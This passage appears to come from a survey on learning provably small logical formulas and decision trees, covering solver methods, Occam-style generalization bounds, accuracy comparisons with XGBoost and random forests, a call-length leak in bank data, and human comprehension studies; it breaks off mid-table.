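Quant-BnB works directly on numeric features, using quantiles to rule out many thresholds at once. According to *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026), it struggles beyond depth three, and a dynamic program stopped early can leave a tree worse than a greedy one. Vidal and Ferry describe two newer programs that address such limits. Blossom (2023) can return a usable tree whenever the user stops it. SPLIT (2025) searches exactly in the upper levels of the tree and greedily near the leaves, so it runs much faster but finds only a near-optimal tree.

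CORELS also uses branch and bound to choose and order rules from its list of candidates. With 189 candidates, there are 6.6 million possible ordered lists of three rules and about 229 billion of five. Adding examples doesn't change these numbers, which helps explain why CORELS can handle so many.

*Column generation* creates candidate rules as needed. It starts with a few rules and solves a relaxed version of the problem, in which the program may select a fraction of a rule. The solution gives each positive example a dual value, the amount by which covering it would reduce the objective. A second search then looks for a new rule that matches positive examples whose total dual value exceeds the rule's penalties for errors and length. If the program starts with only A for the eight items, items 5 and 6 have a dual value of 1 each. The rule ¬B ∧ C matches both and no item labelled 0, so the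 program adds it. When there are no more such rules to add, the relaxed problem is solved optimally, but the best choice of whole rules may still require one that the program never generated.

In *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, Pammer, Fürnkranz and Sinnl (2026) fix the number of rules and let an integer-programming solver choose all their literals at once. They minimise training errors plus a penalty per literal. A simple version of this model needs a yes/no variable for every combination of rule and example, to record whether the rule matches. They eliminate these variables for examples labelled 0. Instead, each rule must contain a literal that is false for the example, or the example counts as an error.

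Pammer and colleagues tested the model on the Adult income data, with more than 48,000 rows and 130 features. After 15 minutes the test accuracy was 76.07%, which is exactly the share of the larger class (37,155 of 48,842 people), so the solver had found nothing better than predicting the same class for everyone. After two hours it reached 80.3%. When it started from the rules of RIPPER, the greedy learner, it reached 85.2% in the same time. Excluding 70% of the literals that RIPPER had not used raised this to 85.5%. Pammer and colleagues give no bounds on how far the rules are from optimal, so these results are improved greedy rules without a proof of optimality.

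### Training first and simplifying the logic afterwards

Soegeng and colleagues train their model, TT-Sparse, with gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks. The model consists of small units that each take a few yes/no features, multiply them by weights, and output 1 if the sum is above zero. For example, a unit might compute 2A − B + C > 0. Trying all eight combinations of the three features shows that this is equivalent to A ∨ (C ∧ ¬B).

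Choosing the features for each unit is difficult because gradient descent needs gradual changes, and a feature is either chosen or not. TT-Sparse scores every feature and computes the output from only the top few, but during training it adjusts the scores as if each feature were partly chosen. For example, if a unit uses three features and the five candidates score −2.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1.4 and 10, it uses the last three. At one setting, training treats the five as 9%, 55%, 57%, 79% and 100% chosen, so it can still raise the score of the second feature, which narrowly missed being used.

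After training, the program lists every combination of each unit's inputs and applies the Quine–McCluskey method from the 1950s, which also inspired the two-step method of Ignatiev and colleagues. The Quine–McCluskey method finds all the groups of literals that fit the unit's output and selects a smallest set that covers it. This is quick because six inputs have only 64 combinations. The formula may give either value for combinations that never occur in the training data, which often allows it to be shorter. For example, the five-literal formula from the counting method would shrink to A ∨ (C ∧ ¬B). For units with six inputs, the average length fell from 19.2 to 7.1 literals. However, the formula and the trained unit may give different answers for a new case whose combination was absent from the training data.

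TT-Sparse handled all 423,680 rows of Covertype, but it gives no guarantee about training errors or total size. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the units' outputs and the original features, so a reader has to add up weights as well as follow the logic, and the Covertype model had 194 literals. A unit also cannot express the parity of two features, because no weighted sum with a single cut-off can. All three researchers are affiliated with Implicant, a company that deploys TT-Sparse commercially.

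### The methods side by side

The table gives the largest dataset for each method and the part of its result that is provably optimal.

| Method | Rows | Features | What is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature selection and counting | 423,680 | 54 | Training errors over the chosen features |
| IMLI | 49,999 | 1,050 | Each batch, given the previous rule |
| Rule listing and set cover | Up to 67,557 in the benchmarks | Up to 384 | Size of a perfect decision set |
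| Local repair of trees | Several thousand | – | Each repaired part |
| CORELS | Hundreds of thousands | At most 28 | Errors plus a price per rule, among the listed rules |
| Dynamic programming for regression trees | 2 million | Yes/no features only | Error plus a price on size |
| Integer programming for rules | More than 48,000 | 130 | Nothing shown within the time limit |
| TT-Sparse | 423,680 | 54 | Length of each unit's formula, on the combinations in the training data |

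## Does the smallest formula predict new cases well?

All the guarantees in the last table apply only to the training data. The training items cover 8 of the 32 possible rows, and the proof that a perfect formula needs six symbols does not show whether the formula labels the other 24 correctly. People who expect small formulas to predict well usually appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. Learning theory has a precise version of this argument, but researchers have disputed how widely it applies since the 1990s.

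### The Occam argument

There are few short formulas, so one is unlikely to fit many random labels by luck. The German credit data have 68 yes/no features. Adding "and", "or" and "not" gives 71 symbols, which can form about 9.2 trillion strings of up to seven symbols. If 43 labels were coin tosses, any given formula would match all 43 with a probability of about 1 in 9 trillion, so one might expect a single formula to fit by luck. With 60 labels, the chance that any of these formulas fits is at most about 1 in 125,000.

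Real labels are not coin tosses, and a poor formula may still be right most of the time. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues dealt with this in 1987, in a paper called *Occam's Razor*. The argument has four steps:

1. The learner fixes a set H of candidate formulas before seeing any data. The training examples and the new cases come independently from the same source.
2. Call a formula bad if it misclassifies more than a share ε of new cases. It gets one random training example right with a probability below 1 − ε, and all m of them with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
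3. H contains at most |H| bad formulas, so the probability that any bad formula fits all the examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm).
4. This probability is at most δ if m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For the 9.2 trillion strings, ln|H| is 29.9. Someone who wants at most 10% error with 95% confidence sets ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, which gives (29.9 + 3.0) / 0.1, or roughly 330 examples. If a formula of up to seven symbols fits 330 random examples perfectly, it is probably right on at least 90% of new cases.

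If the formula may make training errors, the standard bound is m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²), which comes to about 1,680 examples. With that many, the training error of every formula in H is within 10 percentage points of its true error, with 95% confidence. This is more than the perfect case requires because the learner must estimate error rates, whereas a single mistake rules out a formula that has to fit perfectly.

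Both bounds are higher than necessary because they count all strings of symbols, most of which are not well-formed formulas. A richer set of features raises the bounds. The last row below assumes ten numeric columns, each with the 1,891 possible intervals of the age column discussed earlier.

| Candidates, up to seven symbols | Number | Examples needed, perfect fit | Examples needed, errors allowed |
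|---|---|---|---|
| Strings over 68 features | 9.2 × 10¹² | 330 | 1,680 |
| Well-formed formulas over 68 features | 9.1 × 10⁸ | 240 | 1,220 |
| Strings over 18,910 interval features | 9 × 10²⁹ | 720 | 3,630 |

The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of |H|, so a learner with 278 times as many features needs only about twice as many examples.

The bound is uninformative on very small tables. For the eight items, there are about 300,000 strings of up to six symbols over five features, and the bound on the error is 195%.

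### What the bound rewards

A formula's length affects the guarantee only through |H|, the number of candidate formulas. A formula that fits 330 examples would have the same guarantee if it came from a list of 9.2 trillion very long formulas written down before seeing the data. The choice of language matters because it changes how long a formula must be to express a given pattern, and so how many candidates must be counted. With XOR, the parity of eight features takes 15 symbols, while nested "and", "or" and "not" need 64 literals. A learner with XOR therefore gets a much better guarantee if the true pattern is a parity, but the bound doesn't determine which language to choose.

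The set of formulas also has to be fixed in advance, and a solver that lengthens the formula until something fits doesn't do this. One remedy is to split the 5% risk across the lengths, with half for length 1, a quarter for length 2 and so on. A perfect formula of k symbols then needs about 50k + 30 examples for the 10% guarantee, which is 280 for five symbols, 380 for seven and 1,020 for twenty. The smallest perfect formula has the best guarantee available in its language, but with 1,000 rows, each extra symbol raises the guaranteed error by only half a percentage point. For prediction, therefore, proving that a formula is minimal adds little if it is already short and fits the data.

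Length matters most when it grows with the data. In the credit data, the memorising formula uses 68 literals for every row labelled 1, so ln|H| is always far larger than m, and adding data never satisfies the bound. The efficient learners that ten Cate studies, called *Occam algorithms*, must therefore return formulas that grow more slowly than the number of examples.

Philosophers disagree about whether any of this justifies Occam's razor. Sterkenburg (2023) argues in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that it does, with qualifications, based on the guarantee for methods that minimise training error. The argument supports giving the learner a simple set of hypotheses to choose from. This is weaker than claiming that the simplest individual formula is probably true. A 2026 sequel with the same title extends the justification to regularisation, which trades fit for simplicity,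 as a penalty per literal does.

### Too few rows for each combination

In their 2023 study, Jaakkola and colleagues approached overfitting by counting the combinations of feature values, called *types*, instead of the formulas. Three yes/no features give eight types, and no formula can do better than one that gives each type its more common label.

Suppose 70% of the people of one type repay their loans, so the best possible error for this type is 30%. If the sample contains only two of these people, their labels differ with probability 0.42. The formula's error on the sample is then one half, and otherwise it is zero, so it averages 21%. With four people the average is 25.4%. Both averages are below 30% because the formula adapts to the few rows it has. For a type whose labels are pure chance, the best possible error is 50%, but the average error on a sample of two rows is 25%.

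Their theorem limits the total effect. The lowest error that any formula over the chosen features achieves on a sample of n rows is, on average, below the lowest error possible on new cases by at most

½ × √(number of types / n).

For three features and 1,000 rows, this is ½ × √(8/1,000), or about 0.045. Each additional feature doubles the number of types, so the learner needs twice as many rows to keep the same bound. With ten features and 1,000 rows, the bound is 0.51, which is no restriction.

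The theorem compares two minimum errors, but the formula that the learner picks may have a higher true error than the best possible. The Occam bound limits that error. Three features allow 256 yes/no functions, and with 1,000 rows the training error of every one is within 6.8 percentage points of its true error, at 95% confidence. Both results assume that the three features were chosen without looking at the same rows.

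Jaakkola and colleagues also prove that the gap is at least about 0.13 when the labels are pure chance and the probability is spread widely over far more types than rows. The actual gap is much larger in that case because almost every row has a type to itself, so a long enough formula makes almost no training errors but is wrong on half of all new cases.

On the three datasets, training error kept falling as the formula grew, even after the error on held-back rows had levelled off. The extra symbols did little harm to prediction there, but they made the training error misleading.

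### Smallest trees that were not the most accurate

Blumer and colleagues' bound guarantees a level of accuracy for short formulas but does not compare them with longer ones. Murphy and Pazzani made that comparison in *Exploring the Decision Forest* (1994) by building every decision tree that fits a training set. The main pattern to be learned was (X ∧ Y ∧ Z) ∨ (A ∧ B) over five yes/no features. In each trial they trained on 20 of the 32 possible rows and tested on the other 12. A formula can express this pattern with five literals, but a tree needs at least eight questions.

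Average error rose steadily as trees grew from 7 to 16 questions. Among smaller trees, however, those with five questions were on average more accurate than those with four, and those with seven more accurate than those with six. In a run of 1,000 trials, Murphy and Pazzani grouped the training sets by the size of the smallest tree that fitted and recorded which tree size was most likely to be the most accurate.

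| Questions in the smallest perfect tree | Size most likely to be most accurate | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 or 8 | the smallest size itself | 40.1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5 questions | 31.7% |
| 6 or 7 | 8 questions | 28.2% |

In about 60% of the trials, a size larger than the minimum was the better choice. When the smallest tree had six questions, a random tree with eight was more accurate 56% of the time and less accurate 23% of the time.

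A tree with fewer than eight questions cannot express the pattern, so it misclassifies at least one of the 32 rows. If it fits the training set, all of its mistakes are on the test rows. Such a tree can fit only because the training sample happens to lack the rows that would rule it out. Among trees with eight or more questions, smaller ones tend to predict better, as Occam's razor suggests. On average, 4.7% of the eight-question trees that fit the training set classified every row correctly, compared with 1.3% of those with 13 questions.

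Murphy and Pazzani checked several ways the result could be an artefact. It persisted when they discarded unrepresentative training sets, and when they drew training and test rows from the same distribution, as the theory assumes. It did not hold when the pattern was a single feature or an "and" of two features, where the smallest trees were the most accurate. It also did not hold on a dataset about landing the space shuttle, where the error rose with tree size throughout.

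None of this contradicts the bound, which is very weak for 20 examples. Even for trees with four questions over five features, of which there are at most 280,000, it allows an error of 78%. On Murphy and Pazzani's main example, the smallest tree was still more likely to beat a random larger one than to lose to it. They recommend simple trees when nothing is known about the pattern. That preference suits simple patterns, and a preference for complicated trees would rarely find an accurate one, because so many of them fit the data. They suggest reading Occam's razor as a claim about which patterns are common in the world. If most patterns are simple, preferring small trees works well, but if most are as complicated as theirs, some other preference may do better.

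Webb's *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* (1996) challenged the principle by deliberately enlarging decision trees. Webb's program took trees from C4.5, a standard greedy learner, and looked for parts of each leaf that no training example had reached. If nearby examples elsewhere in the tree pointed to another class, the program added a branch there. The larger trees gave the same answers on the training data and were, on average, more accurate on new cases. So a larger tree can predict better than a smaller one that fits the training data equally well, provided that its extra branches rest on a sensible assumption, here that similar cases tend to belong to the same class. The experiment does not show that extra branches help in general.

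Domingos (1999) separated two claims about simplicity that often go under the same name. As Hocquette and Cropper (2026) summarise them in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, the first is that if two models are equally accurate on new cases, the simpler is preferable because simplicity is desirable in itself. This is widely accepted and is why most people in this field want short formulas. The second is that if two models are equally accurate on the training data, the simpler is preferable because it will probably predict better. Hocquette and Cropper call this generally incorrect, though they note that Esmeir and Markovitch found support for it in decision trees in 2007. They also cite Zahálka and Železný (2011), who traced overfitting to the number of hypotheses a learner tests and not to their complexity. That agrees with the bound, in which only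 the size of H matters.

Hocquette and Cropper compared seven objectives for learning rules with variables, including the smallest size, the fewest training errors and the shortest description (size plus errors). Earlier comparisons had used greedy learners, so their results mixed the effect of the objective with that of the search. Hocquette and Cropper instead extended Popper, the solver-based rule learner, to find provably optimal programs for each objective. On more than 1,000 tasks from over 20 domains, no objective was always best. Minimising training errors or description length did best overall, and minimising size sometimes improved predictions and sometimes made them worse. Minimising description length did poorly when there were few positive examples, because a rule then prevents too few errors to offset its length.

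### Optimal trees against greedy trees

Solver researchers tend to be more optimistic. Yu and colleagues write that optimal sparse models "generalize very well". Other researchers have worried that an exact search overfits more than a greedy one. A greedy learner searches only a small part of H, while a solver finds the formula in all of H that fits the data best, and that formula may fit best by chance.

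The comparison of decision trees by van der Linden and colleagues is the largest test of this question so far. On 109 real datasets, they compared CART, the usual greedy learner, with a dynamic program that finds the most accurate tree of a given size, and chose the size by cross-validation. The optimal trees were more accurate on new cases by 1.3 percentage points with a depth limit of three, 1.6 points with a limit of four, and 1.7 points with a limit of five. CART without a depth limit was slightly more accurate than the optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large.

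Earlier studies disagreed because they limited tree size differently. Bertsimas and Dunn reported in 2017 that optimal trees were 1 to 2 points better than CART trees with the same depth limit. Zharmagambetov and colleagues found in 2021 that CART often won, but they let CART grow to depth 30, while the optimal trees had at most four levels or, for one program, an average of at most 3.4 leaves. An optimal tree beats a greedy tree of the same size, but the greedy tree can usually catch up by growing larger.

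More data did not close the gap between CART and optimal trees, contrary to what some researchers had expected. When van der Linden and colleagues generated data from random trees of depth three, both methods reached 100% accuracy with more than 1,000 rows, but CART used 11 leaves and the optimal tree used the correct eight. When limited to depth four, one level deeper than the true trees, CART stayed at about 98% accuracy however many rows it had. On a dataset about electricity prices, the two methods were about equally accurate with 10,000 training rows, but the optimal tree had eight leaves and CART had more than a hundred.

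The worry about overfitting was partly justified. On small samples of three large datasets, optimal trees of fixed depth were less accurate than greedy trees of the same depth. Once van der Linden and colleagues tuned the size, the optimal trees were consistently more accurate, and they remained so on artificial data with some wrong labels.

Unrestricted CART was more accurate than the optimal trees when there was little noise and the true pattern was a weighted sum of the features, which a small tree expresses badly. This is the same problem as in Murphy and Pazzani's experiment. A small model predicts well only if its language can express the pattern, or something close to it, compactly.

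"Optimal" in this study means the most accurate tree within a size limit chosen by cross-validation. The results therefore support searching thoroughly among small models that may make training errors. They are not evidence for choosing the smallest tree with no training errors, which has to grow until it fits every mislabelled row.

### Formulas written by language models

Recent evidence about length and prediction also comes from formulas written by language models rather than found by a solver. In *ABD*, Batzoglou (2026) gave 11 language models 600 tasks. Each task shows several small "worlds" of 9 to 12 objects, with their properties and the links between them, and a rule that some objects break. For example, the rule might be that every object linked to an object with property P has property Q. The model has to write a single formula that picks out the exceptions in all the worlds,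 such as "has an S-link to some object". An SMT solver checks whether the rule holds for the remaining objects, first in these worlds and then in five new ones.

The generator used a reference formula to build the worlds in each task. Batzoglou compared formulas on tasks for which several models had found a valid answer. Of the formulas no longer than the reference, 85% still worked in the fresh worlds, compared with 28% of the longer ones. GPT-5.4 wrote by far the longest valid formulas, with a mean size of 66 (counting every operator, property and variable), and its formulas worked in the fresh worlds on 25% of all tasks. Formulas from Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-Reasoner, with a mean size of 11, worked on 82% and 81% of all tasks. Batzoglou attributes the difference to case-splitting, where a long formula lists the exceptions in the worlds shown instead of describing what they have in common.

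The comparison somewhat favors short formulas. A formula that marks too many objects as exceptions passes the solver's check more easily than a precise one, and a formula that marks every object as an exception always passes, since the general rule then applies to nothing. Batzoglou counts the exceptions beyond the minimum the solver finds necessary. Among the formulas that still worked, this excess was higher on the fresh worlds than on the old ones, by 0.95 per world for the shorter formulas and 0.52 for the longer ones.

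The smallest formulas were the least precise. In the tasks with complete information, Claude Opus 4.6's formulas of size below 15 survived 98% of the time, but their excess grew by 1.5 exceptions per world. Its formulas of size 15 to 29 survived 62% of the time, and their excess grew by 0.6. A formula can be too short to separate the real exceptions from objects that resemble them, just as a four-question tree was too small for Murphy and Pazzani's pattern.

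## Accuracy compared with black-box classifiers

A short formula can predict new cases well and still be less accurate than a model thousands of times larger. Most direct comparisons come from Jaakkola's group in Tampere, which reports that formulas with a handful of symbols are about as accurate as black-box models on many of the datasets it used. On some of those datasets, however, no model does much better than predicting the same class for every case.

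### Formulas beside published error rates

Jaakkola and colleagues (2023) compared their formulas' errors on held-out data with error rates that other researchers published for the same three datasets. The last column below gives the error of the *majority guess*, which always predicts the more common class.

| Dataset | Symbols | Formula | Naive Bayes | Best other published result | Majority guess |
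|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 6 | 27% | 25% | 24% (neural network) | 30% |
| Breast cancer | 8 | 4.7% | 2.6% | 3.2% (best of many methods) | 35% |
| Ionosphere radar signals | 7 | 14% | 10% | 4% (neural network) | 36% |

The breast cancer formula captures much of the pattern in the data, but it makes more errors than naive Bayes, a simple method that weighs each feature separately. The formula classifies a tumour as benign unless the cell-shape score is above the median and either the epithelial cells are large or both the clump thickness and bare-nuclei scores are high. Its error rate corresponds to about 16 errors among the 341 test patients, compared with about 9 for naive Bayes.

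The German credit result is much weaker. The data contain 700 good and 300 bad credits, so a classifier that approves every loan is wrong 30% of the time. The formula lowers that error rate by 3 percentage points, and the neural network lowers it by 6.

The published figures come from other splits of the data, so they are only rough comparisons. According to the documentation of the ionosphere data, the neural network's test set had about 150 radar readings, of which 123 were "good". Always predicting "good" would have been wrong on about 17% of them. The network was wrong on 4%, so it removed roughly three quarters of those errors. The formula removed about 60% of the errors of the majority guess, from 36% to 14%. The network still did clearly better, but by less than the error rates of 14% and 4% suggest.

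### Tuned rivals on the same data

The comparison is fairer when all the methods are run on the same data. In 2024 Jaakkola and colleagues split each of seven datasets into ten parts and tested every method on each part in turn, after training it on the other nine. They compared the formulas with XGBoost and random forests, each tuned with 100 trials. XGBoost could use up to 5,900 trees and the random forests up to 3,000, while the formulas averaged between 2.3 and 8.8 symbols. The gap in accuracy ranged from under one percentage point on the bank marketing data to four points on the German credit data.

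The largest gap of four points is presumably for the best of the three formula methods (medians, chosen thresholds and chosen intervals) on each dataset. Picking the best method after seeing the test results makes the formulas look slightly more accurate than they are. In the same group's study of feature selection, the median method was seven points behind XGBoost on the student dropout data.

That study by Jaakkola and colleagues covers 12 datasets. Below, "formula search" is the 2023 program, and "features first" is the faster method that picks at most ten features and then counts labels. All figures are percentages of correct predictions.

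| Dataset | Majority guess | Formula search | Features first | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 88.5 | 88.9 | 88.8 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| Breast cancer | 65.0 | 95.5 | 95.9 | 97.1 | 97.4 |
| Congressional voting | 61.4 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 95.4 | 96.1 |
| German credit | 70.0 | 70.1 | 70.8 | 74.7 | 74.3 |
| Heart disease | 54 | 73.6 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 81.8 |
| Hepatitis | 79 | 79.4 | 80.7 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
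| Student dropout | – | 80.4 | 81.1 | 87.4 | 86.7 |
| Colon tissue | 64.5 | – | 80.6 | 72.6 | 83.9 |
| Covertype | 50 | – | 74.7 | 97.8 | 97.6 |
| Electricity | 50 | – | 72.1 | 93.3 | 88.1 |
| Eye movement | 50 | – | 55.3 | 67.2 | 65.0 |
| Road safety | 50 | – | 73.1 | 83.2 | 80.0 |

The student data have three outcomes, which Jaakkola and colleagues merged into two, and the majority guess depends on how they did it.

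In the bank data, 4,000 of 4,521 customers declined the offer, so always predicting "no" is right 88.5% of the time. The best black box is only 0.6 percentage points better. On hepatitis, where about 79% of the patients survived, neither black box beat always predicting survival. Formulas match black boxes on these two datasets because no method did much better than guessing the majority class.

On the German credit data, the black boxes improved on the guess by more than four points and the formulas by less than one. One formula the threshold method found is "the value is not 10,876 or more". The value must be the size of the loan, since no other column has values that high. Few loans in the data are that large, so applying the formula would mean granting almost every loan.

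Matching the black-box models is a stronger result on the heart disease data, where always guessing the more common class is right only 54% of the time. The features-first method reached 81.2% accuracy, between XGBoost and the random forest. In two of the ten splits it returned the formula (p₁ ∧ p₂) ∨ (p₁ ∧ ¬p₃) ∨ (p₂ ∧ ¬p₃), where the features concern a colour test of blood vessels, a thallium scan and chest pain. The formula is true exactly when at least two of p₁, p₂ and ¬p₃ hold. It scored 76.7% on one test set and 86.7% on the other, each with about 30 patients, so differences of one point between methods on this dataset could easily be due to chance.

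On the voting data, a single vote in Congress was enough to identify a member's party 96.3% of the time, slightly more often than either black-box model. As Jaakkola and colleagues note, Holte had already found in 1993 that rules with one feature were often not far behind the best decision trees of the time.

On the breast cancer data, the logical formula misclassifies about 28 of 683 patients, compared with 20 for XGBoost and 18 for the random forest, a gap of 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points.

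### When accuracy is the wrong measure

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, which is wrong for loans. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* includes a cost matrix that assigns a cost of 5 to accepting a bad customer and 1 to refusing a good one. Under this matrix, granting loans to all 1,000 applicants in the dataset has a total cost of 1,500, while refusing them all has a total cost of 700.

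If accepting a bad customer costs 5 and refusing a good one costs 1, the six-symbol formula of 2023 does worse than refusing everyone, which costs 700. The formula refuses only applicants with a negative balance, who number 274 of the 1,000. It makes 270 errors, 30 fewer than accepting everyone would, so it must refuse exactly 30 more bad customers than good ones. It therefore refuses at most 152 bad customers and 122 good ones, and accepts at least 148 bad customers. The total cost is at least 740 for the bad customers accepted plus 122 for the good ones refused, or 862. The solver could have minimised this cost instead of the number of errors.

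The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the credit data, describes the bad credits as heavily oversampled, so the 70% share of good customers does not match the bank's actual share. It also warns of severe errors in the coding information of the older file, which most researchers use. These errors do not affect a formula's measured accuracy, because the solver works with the codes, but they do affect readability, since the words shown for a code, such as "negative balance", may be wrong.

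### A leak in the bank data

The bank marketing data record phone calls in which a Portuguese bank offered a savings deposit. In four of the ten splits, the threshold method of Jaakkola and colleagues returned a formula that predicts "yes" if the customer has subscribed before or the call lasted at least 767 seconds, with the number of seconds varying slightly between splits. Accuracy on the four test sets ranged from 88.1% to 90.3%, which is barely better than always predicting "no".

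The formula is also short enough for a reader to see from its three symbols that it relies on the length of the call. This means nobody could use it to decide whom to phone, because the length is unknown until the call ends, and by then the bank also knows whether the customer has subscribed. The description of the data in R Documentation's *bank* recommends dropping the call-length column from any realistic model.

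Jaakkola and colleagues explain the formula by saying a customer is likely to subscribe if the telemarketer can keep them on the line. Causation may run the other way, since a customer who has decided to subscribe may stay on the line to arrange it.

XGBoost and the random forest could also use the call-length column, and their accuracy of about 89% doesn't show whether they relied on it. An analyst could find out with a tool that ranks features by importance, but would have to think to check. The formula is also easy to fix. Deleting the part about the call leaves "has subscribed before", which the bank knows in advance. This may not be the best rule without call length, so the solver should search again with that column removed.

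### Where short formulas fall behind

On the seven datasets at the top of the table, the features-first formulas were on average 1.2 points less accurate than XGBoost. On Covertype, Electricity, Eye movement and Road safety, the average gap was 16.6 points. These four come from a benchmark whose creators chose datasets that were "not too easy", which works against simple models. The other seven are easier and favour simple models, and on some of them there is almost no accuracy left to gain. Because the choice of datasets affects both averages, neither is a good guide to the gap on a new dataset.

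Part of the accuracy gap arises because the method splits every number at its median, while XGBoost uses the original numbers. The eight columns of the electricity data, for example, become 14 yes/no features. A better binarisation would probably help, but it might not keep the formulas short. One formula for the road safety data already has 13 literals in three groups and is 73.2% accurate.

Short formulas do especially badly when many features each carry a little information. Suppose 25 independent features each agree with the label 60% of the time. A majority vote of all 25 is right about 85% of the time, and a model that adds up evidence, as XGBoost does, can come close to that accuracy. The best formula over three of the features is "at least two of the three", which is right 65% of the time. Using five features raises this to 68% but takes 15 literals if the formula has only "and",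 "or" and "not".

Images and text are extreme cases of this. A single pixel carries almost no information about what a picture shows, and moving the picture slightly changes most pixels but not what it shows. Sensor signals can be similar. The ionosphere data consist of 34 radar measurements, and Jaakkola and colleagues expected that splitting them at the median would reduce accuracy.

The black boxes in these comparisons are no longer the strongest available. By 2025, TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables, had overtaken tuned models like XGBoost on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Nine of the 12 datasets are below that size. Comparing against TabPFN would probably widen the accuracy gaps on those nine, except where the features hold little more predictive information, as seems to be the case with hepatitis.

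The formula can also do well on small datasets. The colon data have about 6,000 yes/no features derived from genes, but only 62 tissue samples. The formula was usually "p₁ or p₂", and it misclassified 12 samples, compared with 17 for XGBoost and 10 for the random forest. With so few samples, these differences could easily be due to chance.

### Comparisons without a black box

The large experiments with SAT and integer programming provide less evidence on this question, because they compare rule learners and decision trees with each other. In their 2021 tests, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues also counted a program's accuracy as 0% on any problem it did not finish in time, which affects the headline averages. The table shows the effect on three of the programs.

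| Program | Solved, of 1,065 | Average, unfinished runs as 0% | Average over solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPER | 1,048 | 68.1% | 69.2% |
| Sparse decision sets, λ = 0.5 | 1,024 | 60.9% | 63.3% |
| IMLI with one rule | 802 | 50.7% | 67.3% |

IMLI's low score in the third column is mostly due to its speed. The last column is not a like-for-like comparison either, because each program solved a different set of problems. Many of the sparse decision sets also just predict the majority class.

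On the problems that every program solved, the perfect models had an average test accuracy of 85.9%, compared with 80.5% for RIPPER and 67.4% for the sparse decision sets. These problems had to be easy enough for the slowest program, so they probably have unusually simple patterns. Yu and colleagues say that no model could score higher than 85.9% on them. Their experiment does not support this, because a model that fits the training rows perfectly can still be less accurate on unseen rows than another model.

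Pammer and colleagues tested their integer-programming method on nine public datasets. It reached an average accuracy of 99.0%, against 97.5% for a SAT-based learner and 97.3% for the greedy decision trees of CART. Some of these datasets have labels that follow an exact logical rule, so a black-box classifier can at best match a formula that expresses the rule. In the tic-tac-toe data, for example, the label records whether X has won, which is an "or" of eight lines of three squares. A formula of 24 literals expresses this exactly, and the method classified every test row correctly.

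### Replacing a black box or summarising it

In all these comparisons, the solver fits the formula to the true labels, and the formula replaces the black box. A solver can also fit a formula to a black box's predictions. The black box is then still used to make the predictions, and the formula summarises its behaviour. The summary is judged by how often it agrees with the black box, whether or not the black box is right.

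Jaakkola and colleagues describe two ways to collect the predictions. One is to run the black box on every possible combination of feature values. The data then include every possible input, so the formula cannot overfit, and a long enough formula matches the black box exactly. This works for ten yes/no features, but the 68 features of the credit data have far too many combinations. Many combinations are also impossible, such as an applicant in two employment categories at once, and a formula may need extra symbols to match the black box's predictions for them.

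The other way is to run the black box on real or typical cases. The formula then matches the black box most closely where cases are common, but it can overfit again, so it needs testing on held-back cases.

The eight-item table shows how such a summary can go wrong. Suppose the black box is the decision tree that starts with B, and the solver is given only its predictions for the eight items. The smallest formula that matches them all is A ∨ (C ∧ ¬B), but it differs from the tree on the four possible rows that have A and neither B nor C. Running the tree on all 32 possible rows would reveal the difference. The smallest formula that matches the tree on every row would be (A ∧ B) ∨ (C ∧ ¬B), which has eight symbols instead of six.

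High agreement does not guarantee a faithful summary, just as high accuracy can be uninformative. If a model predicts "no" for 95% of the bank's customers, a formula that always predicts "no" agrees with it 95% of the time but explains nothing about the other 5%.

A summary's agreement with the black box is also a poor measure of its accuracy. With two classes, exactly one of them is right when they disagree. Suppose the black box is wrong on 10% of cases and the summary disagrees with it on 10%. The summary is always right if the disagreements are the black box's errors, but wrong on 20% of cases if they all fall where the black box is right. Anyone who wants to replace the black box with a summary therefore has to test the summary against the true labels.

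## Do people understand shorter formulas better?

On several datasets, using a short formula reduces accuracy, and the usual reason for accepting the loss is that people can read the formula. This reasoning assumes that when two models predict equally well, people use the smaller one faster and with fewer mistakes. Experiments can test that assumption.

People may use a model to predict its answer for a given case, check a claim about it (for example, that changing one feature would reverse the answer), look for an error in it, or judge whether it is plausible. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, call a model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. A model can have one property without the other. For example,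 a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days is easy to apply, but few people would accept it.

### Learning a rule from examples

The best-known evidence that formula length matters comes from a task in which people have to find the rule themselves. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Feldman showed 215 people drawings of "amoebas" that differed in three or four yes/no features, such as the size and shading of their nuclei. Participants saw every possible amoeba for 10 to 20 seconds, sorted into members and non-members of an invented species. They then saw the amoebas one at a time and had to say which ones belonged. Feldman tested 41 kinds of rule and measured each by the number of literals in its shortest formula.

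Accuracy fell as the number of literals rose. People also did better when the smaller of the two groups was the species. Together, these factors explained about half of the variation in accuracy. The formula for the eight-item table, A ∨ (C ∧ ¬B), is true of five of the eight combinations of A, B and C. Its negation, ¬A ∧ (B ∨ ¬C), also has three literals, but based on Feldman's results, people should learn it more easily because it is true of only three combinations.

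Six of the rules come from a 1961 experiment by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins. Each divides the eight combinations of three features into two groups of four. People find rule I easiest and rule II next. Rules III, IV and V are about equally hard, and rule VI is the hardest.

| Rule | True when | Literals, Feldman | Literals, corrected | Mental models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | a is absent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
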